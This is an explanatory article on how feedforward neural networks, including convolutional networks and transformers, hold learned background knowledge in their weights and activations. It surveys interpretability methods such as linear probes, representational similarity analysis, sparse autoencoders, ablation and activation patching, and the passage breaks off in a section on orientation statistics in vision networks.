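# How feedforward neural networks represent background knowledge in their intermediate layers

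## What does it mean for a feedforward network to have background knowledge?

A feedforward neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives and passes them to the next layer, and nothing flows back within a single pass. The layers between the input and the output are called intermediate, or hidden, layers. Feedforward networks can recognise objects in photographs and convert spelling into sound, and they include transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

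A feedforward network's background knowledge is the information about the world that it has learned and that affects how it processes an input, but that the input does not supply. For example, two networks with the same layout can give different answers to the same photograph if they learned from different examples. Engineers study this knowledge to find out why models answer as they do. It also bears on the older question of how past experience shapes what a perceiver sees. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took hidden nodes as a model of this process.

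### Layers, weights and activations

In the simplest design, layer $l$ computes

$$h_l = f(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ is the list of numbers from the layer below, and $h_0$ is the input. The matrix $W_l$ sets how strongly each of those numbers affects each unit in the new layer. The list $b_l$ contains one bias per unit, a constant that the layer adds regardless of the input. The higher a unit's bias, the less input it needs to become active. The function $f$ is a simple nonlinearity, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Without it, the stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can. At the output, softmax usually turns the final scores into probabilities that sum to one.

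The network in Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* shows these parts on a small scale. It converts written English words to their pronunciation. Its input is a window of thirteen letter positions, its single hidden layer has 300 units, and its output is the sound of the letter at the centre of the window. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, it pronounced all of them correctly, including irregular ones, as well as 98.8 per cent of 166 made-up words. It had not been given the pronunciations of the made-up words, so it must have learned regularities of English spelling, such as the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it.

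Training is how the regularities get in. The weights start out random. The training algorithm runs some examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation then works out how the loss would change with each weight, and the algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \nabla L(w_k)$$

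where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss. It repeats this many times over. As Bullinaria explains, the weight changes that many examples have in common reinforce one another, while the rest tend to cancel, so the network drifts towards the most regular mapping that fits the data. Backpropagation does send signals backwards, but only during training. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and the forward pass is all that remains.

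A trained network contains weights (the term usually covers the biases too), which are the same for every input, and activations, the values of $h_l$, which it computes afresh for each input. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, describe the weights as a representation of past data and the activations as a representation of data the network has not seen before. After training, they write, the weights are "all that is left of past experience". They also propose gauging what a weight contains by perturbing it and seeing how much the loss rises. If the loss does not change, the weight contained nothing that mattered to the task.

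The reading network also illustrates two meanings of "context". When the "i" of "pine" is at the centre of the window, the final "e" is present context because it is also in the window. The learned context is the knowledge, stored in the weights, that a final "e" changes the sound of an "i". The network needs both to pronounce the word. An untrained network receives the "e" but can't use it sensibly, and a trained network that receives only the "i" has to fall back on the letter's most common sound.

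### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most of the vision experiments on background knowledge use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, to every patch of the image and records how well each patch matches it. Pooling steps then summarise neighbouring values, for instance by keeping only the largest. Units in early layers respond to a few pixels, while units several layers up draw on a large part of the image. An object's surroundings can therefore affect how the network classifies it, even though no component is dedicated to that task. Elezi (2020), in *Exploiting Contextual Information with Deep Neural Networks*, describes earlier experiments in which an object detector recognised a fridge in a kitchen but classified it as an aeroplane or a bird when the experimenters pasted it into the sky. The sky was context present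 in the image, but the detector had learned the link between skies and aeroplanes beforehand.

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and patches of an image in a vision model. It turns each token into a vector, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads copy information between positions, and then an MLP layer processes each position separately. The MLP layer uses two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them, which is close to applying the layer equation twice. Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream. In a language model, the last step converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

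Attention departs from the layer equation because how much one position draws on another varies with the text. But the matrices that determine this are fixed weights. A trained transformer is still one fixed function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next token, as *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (2026) defines it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) points out that the forward pass is deterministic. When a chatbot answers the same question differently on two occasions, the variation normally comes from a random draw among likely tokens after the pass.

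A language model is feedforward because information does not loop back within a pass. The model builds on its own earlier words by adding each token it produces to the input and starting a new pass. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a problem this causes. In one of its examples, Fred takes the day off, gets out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. Experiments by Lepori and others on the language model Gemma 2 found that the shallow layers hold a mixture of the two senses of "bank", and that only deep layers settle on the river. The shallow layers can't use that result when the model processes later words, so a question about cash machines can trigger the wrong sense. Newer models make this mistake much less often. Written-out reasoning is one way around the problem, since it puts a deep layer's result into words that the shallow layers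 receive as input in later passes.

One exception is the looped transformer, which applies the same group of layers several times before it gives an output. *LoopSpec* (2026) writes this as $H^{(r)} = \mathcal{B}(H^{(r-1)})$ for $r = 1, \dots, R$. If the number of repeats is fixed, one can unroll the loop into a longer feedforward network whose layers share weights, so the argument that follows also covers this case.

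### What the layers can and cannot add

If the weights are fixed, the activations are a function of the input. That has a consequence which is easy to overlook. Write $S$ for the scene in front of the camera, $X$ for the image and $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for the activations of successive layers. The scene affects the activations only through the image, so they form a chain:

$$S \to X \to h_1 \to \dots \to h_n$$

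For any such chain, the data-processing inequality of information theory gives

$$I(S;X) \ge I(S;h_1) \ge \dots \ge I(S;h_n)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is short. Anyone who has the image and the weights can compute the activations, so the activations cannot contain anything about the scene that the image lacks. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proves a version for any deterministic layered model, concerning information about which features belong to which object. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, put the general point in five words: "New information is never added".

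A feedforward network's background knowledge is in the function it learns during training. This knowledge cannot add information about a particular input. If a photograph is too blurred to separate a dog from a wolf, training can improve the network's guess but cannot recover which animal it was. Suppose someone crops a photograph so that only a polar bear is left, and units that respond to ice still become active. Polar bears usually stand on ice, so the bear's pixels were already evidence of ice, and training supplied the rule for inferring ice from the bear.

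A layer can at best preserve the information it receives, but it can make that information easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same image file printed as code. The printout contains all the information, but nobody could recognise the lion from it quickly enough to escape. To measure how usable the information is at each layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, they trained a linear classifier to identify the object from that layer's activations. The classifier's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 in the last block. Some of that drop may be an artefact, since later layers gave the classifier more values to work with. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six successive blocks that all supplied the same number of values, and that improvement must come from how the network rearranges the information.

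Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that a reader can actually run, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ is

$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$$

that is, the best average loss those predictors can reach without seeing $X$, minus the best they can reach with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, processing can raise it. An intercepted message in code already determines the plain text, given unlimited computing power, yet it is worth nothing to most readers until someone decrypts it. In a neural network the reader of each layer is the next layer, which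 can do little more than take weighted sums, so it matters a great deal whether a distinction is there in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to the weights. It defines a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. One motivating case is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at board games without human examples. By the paper's account, AlphaZero's weights contain a lot of structure, because a player that cannot compute every consequence of the rules has to learn the patterns that result. Classical information theory implies instead that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because short rules generated all of its training data.

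Making some distinctions explicit usually means discarding others. A dog classifier doesn't need to know the exact lighting, and Achille and colleagues argue that networks with less information in their weights necessarily become insensitive to such irrelevant variation. Convolutional networks do lose much of this information, since images reconstructed from their late layers lack many details. For standard transformer language models, however, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost surely produce different final activations. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from a layer's activations. The proof assumes smooth components and does not cover rounding the numbers to low precision, for example. Still,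 "discarding" a distinction in a language model mostly means that it stops affecting the output, since the text remains recoverable in principle.

### A prior stored in a bias

The simplest piece of background knowledge is a prior: how probable an answer is before any evidence comes in. A single unit can hold one. Suppose the unit has to decide between two objects, A and B, that look alike. Bayes' rule in logarithmic form is

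$$\log \frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)} + \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

or, in words, log posterior odds equal log likelihood ratio plus log prior odds. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, shows that a unit with the common logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ computes this posterior exactly if its bias equals the log prior odds and each of its weights equals the log likelihood ratio for one piece of evidence. The pieces of evidence must be independent of one another once the object is given, which in real images is at best roughly true.

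Now suppose the image favours B by two to one, so the evidence contributes $\log(1/2) = -0.69$. If A and B were equally common in training, the bias is 0 and the unit gives $P(A) = 0.33$, so the answer is B. If A was four times as common, the bias is $\log 4 = 1.39$, the sum is $0.69$, and $P(A) = 0.67$, so the answer changes to A even though the image is the same.

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that adding a constant to a score multiplies the odds. Here the bias multiplies them by four, so the unit would answer "B" only if the evidence for B were stronger than four to one. Where A really is four times as common, the second verdict, "A", is right for two in three images like this one. If the network moves to a place where A and B are equally common, the same bias causes errors. McClelland explains many perceptual illusions this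 way, as the result of estimates that are accurate in the world at large but wrong in the laboratory.

In *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities*, Quax, Bosch and colleagues (2021) tested whether training leads a network to store a prior in its biases. They trained a feedforward network with 50 noisy input units and 200 hidden units to sort stimuli into two overlapping classes. They varied how often each class appeared, from 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and gave the network the correct answers but not the frequencies. Its output probabilities came to match those of an ideal Bayesian observer who knew the frequencies. Hidden units that favoured the more common class developed higher biases, while the average weights into and out of the hidden layer showed no such effect.

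In a second experiment, a cue signalled on each trial which class was likelier, and the network learned to shift its prior with the cue while using a single set of weights. When Quax and colleagues switched off the cue's influence on the biases, the effect of the prior almost disappeared. Their design let the cue act only through the biases and the units' sensitivity, so the result shows that this network relied mainly on the biases, but not what a less restricted network would do. The cue is part of the present context, but the network had to learn what it implies about the classes.

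Large language models also have priors of this kind, such as how common each word is. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed one bias vector from the last step of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and its predictions shifted from common words towards rare ones. The mismatch between its average predictions and real word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83, where zero is a perfect match. In GPT-2 xl, the largest version, the same change raised the mismatch only from 0.14 to 0.17. Both models matched word frequencies equally well before the change, so the larger one must hold most of that prior elsewhere. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies one other place, individual neurons that push the output towards or away from the word-frequency distribution. This makes the prior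 harder to find than in the one-unit example, where it could only be in one place.

### Three forms of knowledge

Knowing how common things are is a rather limited form of background knowledge. Trained networks can hold at least three richer forms. They can learn the statistics of sensory input, such as which edges, colours and orientations are common in natural images, regardless of the objects shown. They can learn associations between things, such as that a kitchen makes a fridge more likely and a polar bear makes ice more likely. They can also store facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, which some researchers trace to MLP layers that work like a table of keys and values.

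## How do researchers find out what a hidden layer knows?

For each input, a hidden layer produces hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in the activations or the weights without altering the network. They do this with probes, representational similarity analysis and sparse autoencoders, or by inspecting single units and reading weights directly. They can also use ablation or activation patching to change something inside the network and record what happens to the output.

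### Linear probes

A probe is a simple model that predicts a property of the input from a layer's activations $h$, like the linear classifiers that Alain and Bengio trained on ResNet-50. For a property with several possible values, a linear probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

and training on labelled inputs adjusts only $A$ and $b$, not the network itself. If the probe beats guessing on inputs it has not seen, the property is linearly decodable from that layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that limiting probes to simple functions avoids trivial results. A large enough probe could work out the property by itself, in which case its accuracy would say little about the layer.

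Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose the real task is to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, the experimenter draws a random label for every word in the vocabulary and uses it wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. The random labels follow no rule of English, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

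$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo is recurrent, but probes work the same way on feedforward networks.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
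| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores 97.3 per cent on the real task, a tenth of a point better than the linear probe, but it can also memorise nearly all of the random labels, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe on both tasks.

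Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, making it the least selective probe compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, instead of measuring accuracy, so a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse score.

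Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written-out chain of reasoning would help a model when copied into another run. States from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

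### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis doesn't require a probe. The experimenter shows a network a set of inputs and calculates how differently a layer responds to each pair:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(h_i, h_j)$$

Here $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the layer's activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. If a polar bear and an empty ice field produce activations that correlate at 0.6, their dissimilarity is 0.4. The values for all pairs form a dissimilarity matrix. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* used 96 images, half showing animate things, which gives 4,560 pairs.

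The experimenter then builds a second matrix from the same inputs and correlates the two. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* used the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of the dissimilarities. The second matrix can come from another layer, a brain, the raw pixels, or a table of how often things occur together. Comparing matrices avoids having to match units in one system to units in the other, which *Representational geometry* describes as the method's main convenience.

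A high correlation means that the two systems treat many of the same pairs of inputs as alike, but they can do so for different reasons. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that high scores are easy to obtain, and notes that networks with high scores still fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision. A low correlation is also hard to interpret. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks trained to output features of varying difficulty. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only simple features. This happens because some features account for more of the variation in a layer than others, even when the task requires them equally.

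*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analysed the problem mathematically in deep linear networks. For some types of solution, networks that compute the same function can have different similarity matrices, and the correlation between those matrices can take almost any value. Comparing the matrices is a reliable test of shared function only if the type of solution allows just one similarity matrix.

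### Single units and weights

A more direct approach is to pick one unit and look at the inputs that activate it most. Sometimes these inputs share an obvious theme, but often they don't. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), one annotator examined 50 randomly chosen MLP neurons from the language model Gemma 2 2B, using ten texts for each. Eight neurons responded to a concept, such as a topic, and six to a surface pattern, such as a particular word. The other 36 showed no clear pattern.

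The usual explanation for why a single unit responds to unrelated things is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, even though the directions overlap. A single unit then takes part in many features.

The weights are another place to look, and reading them doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. Ye and colleagues write an MLP layer as

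$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i + c_i)\, v_i + b$$

For each hidden unit $i$, the key $k_i$ and the bias $c_i$ determine which inputs activate the unit, and the value $v_i$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. An experimenter can compare $k_i$ with known input directions, or work out which output words $v_i$ favours. Background knowledge is stored in the weights, so it seems natural to look for it there, and Quax and colleagues did find priors in the biases of a small network. In a deep network, however, an experimenter can't tell from one layer's weights how often a unit is active or what later layers do with its output.

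### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations $x$ from one layer of a finished model:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The list $z$ usually has more entries than $x$, but most of them are zero for any given input. Each entry is one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The simplest version minimises

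$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity in many features at once. Another version, called TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Nothing in the loss refers to human concepts, so whether the features match them is a matter for experiment.

In vision models, features match human-labelled concepts only partially. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). They used two collections of labelled photographs, one with 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and one with 80 kinds of everyday object. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the final-layer representations of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each concept, they picked a few features that together best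 matched the labels. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 if the features are active for exactly the right images. They then subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder, because a larger set of features produces more matches by chance.

Every type of autoencoder scored well below a linear probe on the same representations. On the everyday objects with CLIP, one type scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline with 256 features and 0.40 above it with 2,048. The probe has an advantage because it learns from the labels, unlike the autoencoder. Still, the result means that the layer contains much more information about these concepts than the individual features capture.

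Klotz and colleagues also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in a single respect: 2,933 pairs of birds with one attribute changed and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one object removed. A feature for spotted breasts should become active when the generator adds spots and inactive when it removes them. Their score for this is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in whether the matched features are active. For TopK autoencoders on CLIP's representations of birds, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the better match therefore came from things that merely accompany the attribute.

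Klotz and colleagues matched one feature to "sports ball". The four images that activated it most were all about tennis, but one contained no visible ball. The researchers count this as an error. The model may have inferred a ball from the rest of the scene, which could be a finding for someone studying background knowledge, or the feature may just represent tennis. The top images alone are not enough to tell which.

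Other tests of vision autoencoders are also discouraging. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. The autoencoders reconstructed their inputs well, with $R^2$ between 0.89 and 0.99. To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model captions of image patches along with a feature's activation on each patch, and asked it to describe the feature. The language model then used its description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The captions lose visual detail, which may explain some of the low correlations. In a survey of 16 people, the automatic scores correlated with human ones at 0.62, but this estimate is based on 14 images and its confidence interval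 runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested whether changing a feature makes its meaning clearer. They turned the feature up or down inside the model and converted the altered representation back into an image. Then they asked a language model which of two new photographs would activate the feature more, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For DINOv3 features on one bird dataset, the language model was right 66.3 per cent of the time when shown only the images that activated the feature most. Adding images with low activation raised accuracy to 73.0 per cent, and adding the reconstructions raised it to 74.8 per cent. On ImageNet photographs, the reconstructions lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent.

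Ye and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders improve on a language model's own neurons by running both through SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In one test, a language model summarises what a feature or neuron responds to and then predicts when it will be active. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder features scored 0.78 and MLP neurons scored 0.71. The neurons' score rose to 0.77 when only the ten most active at each position counted. A human annotator could interpret 15 of 50 autoencoder features and 14 of 50 neurons.

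The same test gave 0.68 to an untrained model with random weights. It barely separates trained models from untrained ones, which partly explains the near-tie. The autoencoder was better than the neurons at separating concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession (0.17 against 0.04), though Ye and colleagues found that measure unstable. On present evidence, MLP neurons are a baseline that takes little compute, and autoencoder features ought to beat it before researchers make claims about them.

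### Decodable is not the same as used

One weakness of all the methods so far is that they can find information in a layer that the network doesn't use. A probe can use any direction in the activations that correlates with the label, but the next layer's weights are fixed and may discard that direction.

Ablation tests this by removing something and measuring the effect on the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to properties instead of components. They worked with BERT, a transformer that predicts words. First they trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and projected the activations so that the probe's directions disappeared:

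$$h' = Ph, \qquad \text{with } WP = 0$$

where $W$ holds the probe's weights. They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction before (%) | After removing property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
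|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could tell where phrases begin with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. BERT may have used it in earlier layers. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than the control. When the researchers supplied the part-of-speech labels and retrained the final step, accuracy returned to 92.7 per cent, which suggests that they had removed little else of importance.

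The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. BERT's layers have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing random dimensions did nearly as much damage. The figures also come from tests where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, slightly more than the control did.

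In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single probe that predicts whether Gemma 2 9B, another language model, represents a statement as true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. They then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's own answer is to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. The team then removed small sets of features while the model judged 1,600 statements after being instructed to answer falsely.

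Removing features from both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. When the team chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the rest, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The probe's features were therefore of some use, but its weights were a poor guide to which ones the model relied on.

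Training a probe differently can reduce this problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes probes that put large weights on directions with almost no effect on the output, and compares ordinary probes with ones that pay a penalty for large weights. It also sets a stricter test than removal. The experimenter shifts the represented value of a property $f$ by a chosen amount $\delta f$ and checks whether the output becomes what it should be for $f + \delta f$. The error is

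$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{y} - g(f + \delta f) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the output after the change and $g$ gives the correct output for each value. This requires a task for which the experimenter knows $g$, which is rare outside toy problems.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run instead of removing it. The experimenter chooses two inputs, often called clean and corrupted, that lead to different answers, then runs both and saves the activations. Next, they run the corrupted input again, insert the activation from the clean run at one layer and position, and let the pass continue. If the answer moves towards the clean one, that activation carries information that affects the answer.

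A restoration score puts the effect on a common scale:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is usually the score for the clean answer minus the score for the corrupted one. Suppose $m$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching. Then $R = 6/8 = 0.75$, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. An $R$ of 0 means the patch had no effect, and values below 0 or above 1 are possible. If $m$ hardly differs between the clean and corrupted runs, the denominator is small and $R$ becomes unreliable.

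Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained to count up to ten black shapes on a grid. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy. It has a vector for each image patch and a separate summary vector, which it uses to predict the count. Huang and Chang measured the raw difference in $m$ instead of the restoration score.

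In the middle layers, a probe could recover the total count from the summary vector more than 90 per cent of the time, but replacing that vector with one from an image with a different count changed the answer only in the final layers. A probe recovered the count poorly from the middle-layer vectors of patches that contained a shape, yet replacing those vectors could change the answer from one to two, even when the same shape was already there in both images. By the final layers, the probe was more than 90 per cent accurate on these patches, but replacing their vectors no longer changed the answer.

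Huang and Chang suggest, in an explanation they call preliminary, that attention in the middle layers is still moving information from the shapes into the summary vector, so later layers overwrite whatever the experimenter puts in that vector. Once the transfer is complete, on this account, the patches still contain the count but the model no longer uses them. Probe accuracy can therefore mislead in both directions. The experiment used one small model and very simple images, although the pattern held for 20 pairs of images.

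Researchers use versions of patching to locate stored facts in language models and to study conflicts between an image and what a model has learned.

### Pitfalls of causal tests

An intervention can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. If a unit is normally always active, setting it to zero may change the output because later layers receive unfamiliar input. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) instead replaced activations in a vision-language model with their average over all images and positions. This keeps the values typical for the layer, but the average may not resemble the activation for any single image. Patching uses activations that the model actually produced, but it can combine them in ways that no image would. Huang and Chang took a rectangle's activation from an image of three shapes and inserted it into an image of the rectangle alone. The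 model's answer rose from one to two but never reached three, even when they also inserted the activation of one of the two missing squares.

Experimenters use controls to guard against such artefacts. Elazar and colleagues removed random directions for comparison. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and that removing the shared features reduced the activation's length by only 5.7 per cent on average.

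A null result is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or in a form that the intervention misses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, in which probes were at least 99.9 per cent accurate at every layer. Changing a single direction had the expected effect in Chameleon, but changing one direction or a group of them had no selective effect in BAGEL. The paper concludes that the information in BAGEL is entangled with the model's general abilities, so removing it would damage them.

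### Probing for something the input does not show

Background knowledge is harder to test for. If a photograph shows a polar bear on ice, a probe that detects ice may only be responding to the visible ice. Experimenters therefore cut objects out and place them on plain backgrounds, as with the cropped polar bear earlier.

This design can fail if the experimenter trains the probe on cut-out objects labelled with their usual surroundings. The probe can then learn from the labels that bears go with ice, even if the network only recognises bears. It is safer to train the probe on empty scenes and test it on objects that weren't in its training data. Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem because it involves no training on labels.

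Similar appearance is another rival explanation. Polar bears and ice are both white, so a layer might treat them as alike without having learned that they occur together. One remedy is a partial correlation, which discounts what pixel similarity can explain:

$$r_{HC \cdot P} = \frac{r_{HC} - r_{HP}\, r_{CP}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{HP}^2)(1 - r_{CP}^2)}}$$

If a hidden layer's dissimilarity matrix correlates at 0.4 with the matrix for co-occurrence in the world and at 0.5 with the matrix for the pixels, and those two matrices correlate with each other at 0.6, the partial correlation between the layer and co-occurrence, controlling for the pixels, is only 0.14. Pixels are a crude measure of appearance, however, because two objects can share a texture or shape that a pixel comparison misses. An untrained network with the same layout provides a further baseline. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep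 Neural Networks* (2026) uses this baseline when it measures how much of a layer's input one can reconstruct from its output.

Images with plain backgrounds again raise the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since few training photographs have plain backgrounds. If a layer shows no sign of ice, the experimenter should check that the network still recognises the bear.

The most direct test is to change the training data and retrain the network. If the network learned an association from its examples, a copy trained on examples without that association should lack it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran this test on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and others on an ordinary sample of the same size. In their simplest model,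 which adds up word vectors, a probe recovered tense with 82.2 per cent accuracy after the past-tense training and 82.4 per cent after the ordinary training. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Much of this knowledge came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same simple model from random vectors and trained it on the full dataset, tense accuracy fell from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent. A retraining experiment can therefore miss the source of an association unless it also controls for what the network learned before the main training.

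## Do networks absorb the statistics of the visual world?

Retraining is especially informative in vision, because experimenters can easily change which features are common in a set of photographs. For example, if a network has learned that horizontal edges are common, training it on tilted photographs should teach it that tilted edges are common instead. Experiments like this have traced several preferences in vision networks, some of which resemble human ones, to their training images.

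### Orientation

Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones. People are also better at noticing a slight tilt when a line is close to horizontal or vertical, which psychologists call the oblique effect. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, and an early vision transformer. All three are old by current standards and were trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

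The researchers gave each network an image of a striped patch and calculated how much a layer's activations change as the stripes rotate:

$$D(h;\theta) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the stripes and $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. If a layer had two units whose activations changed by 0.3 and 0.4 per degree, its sensitivity would be $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$. For people, researchers estimate a similar quantity from the smallest tilt a person can detect.

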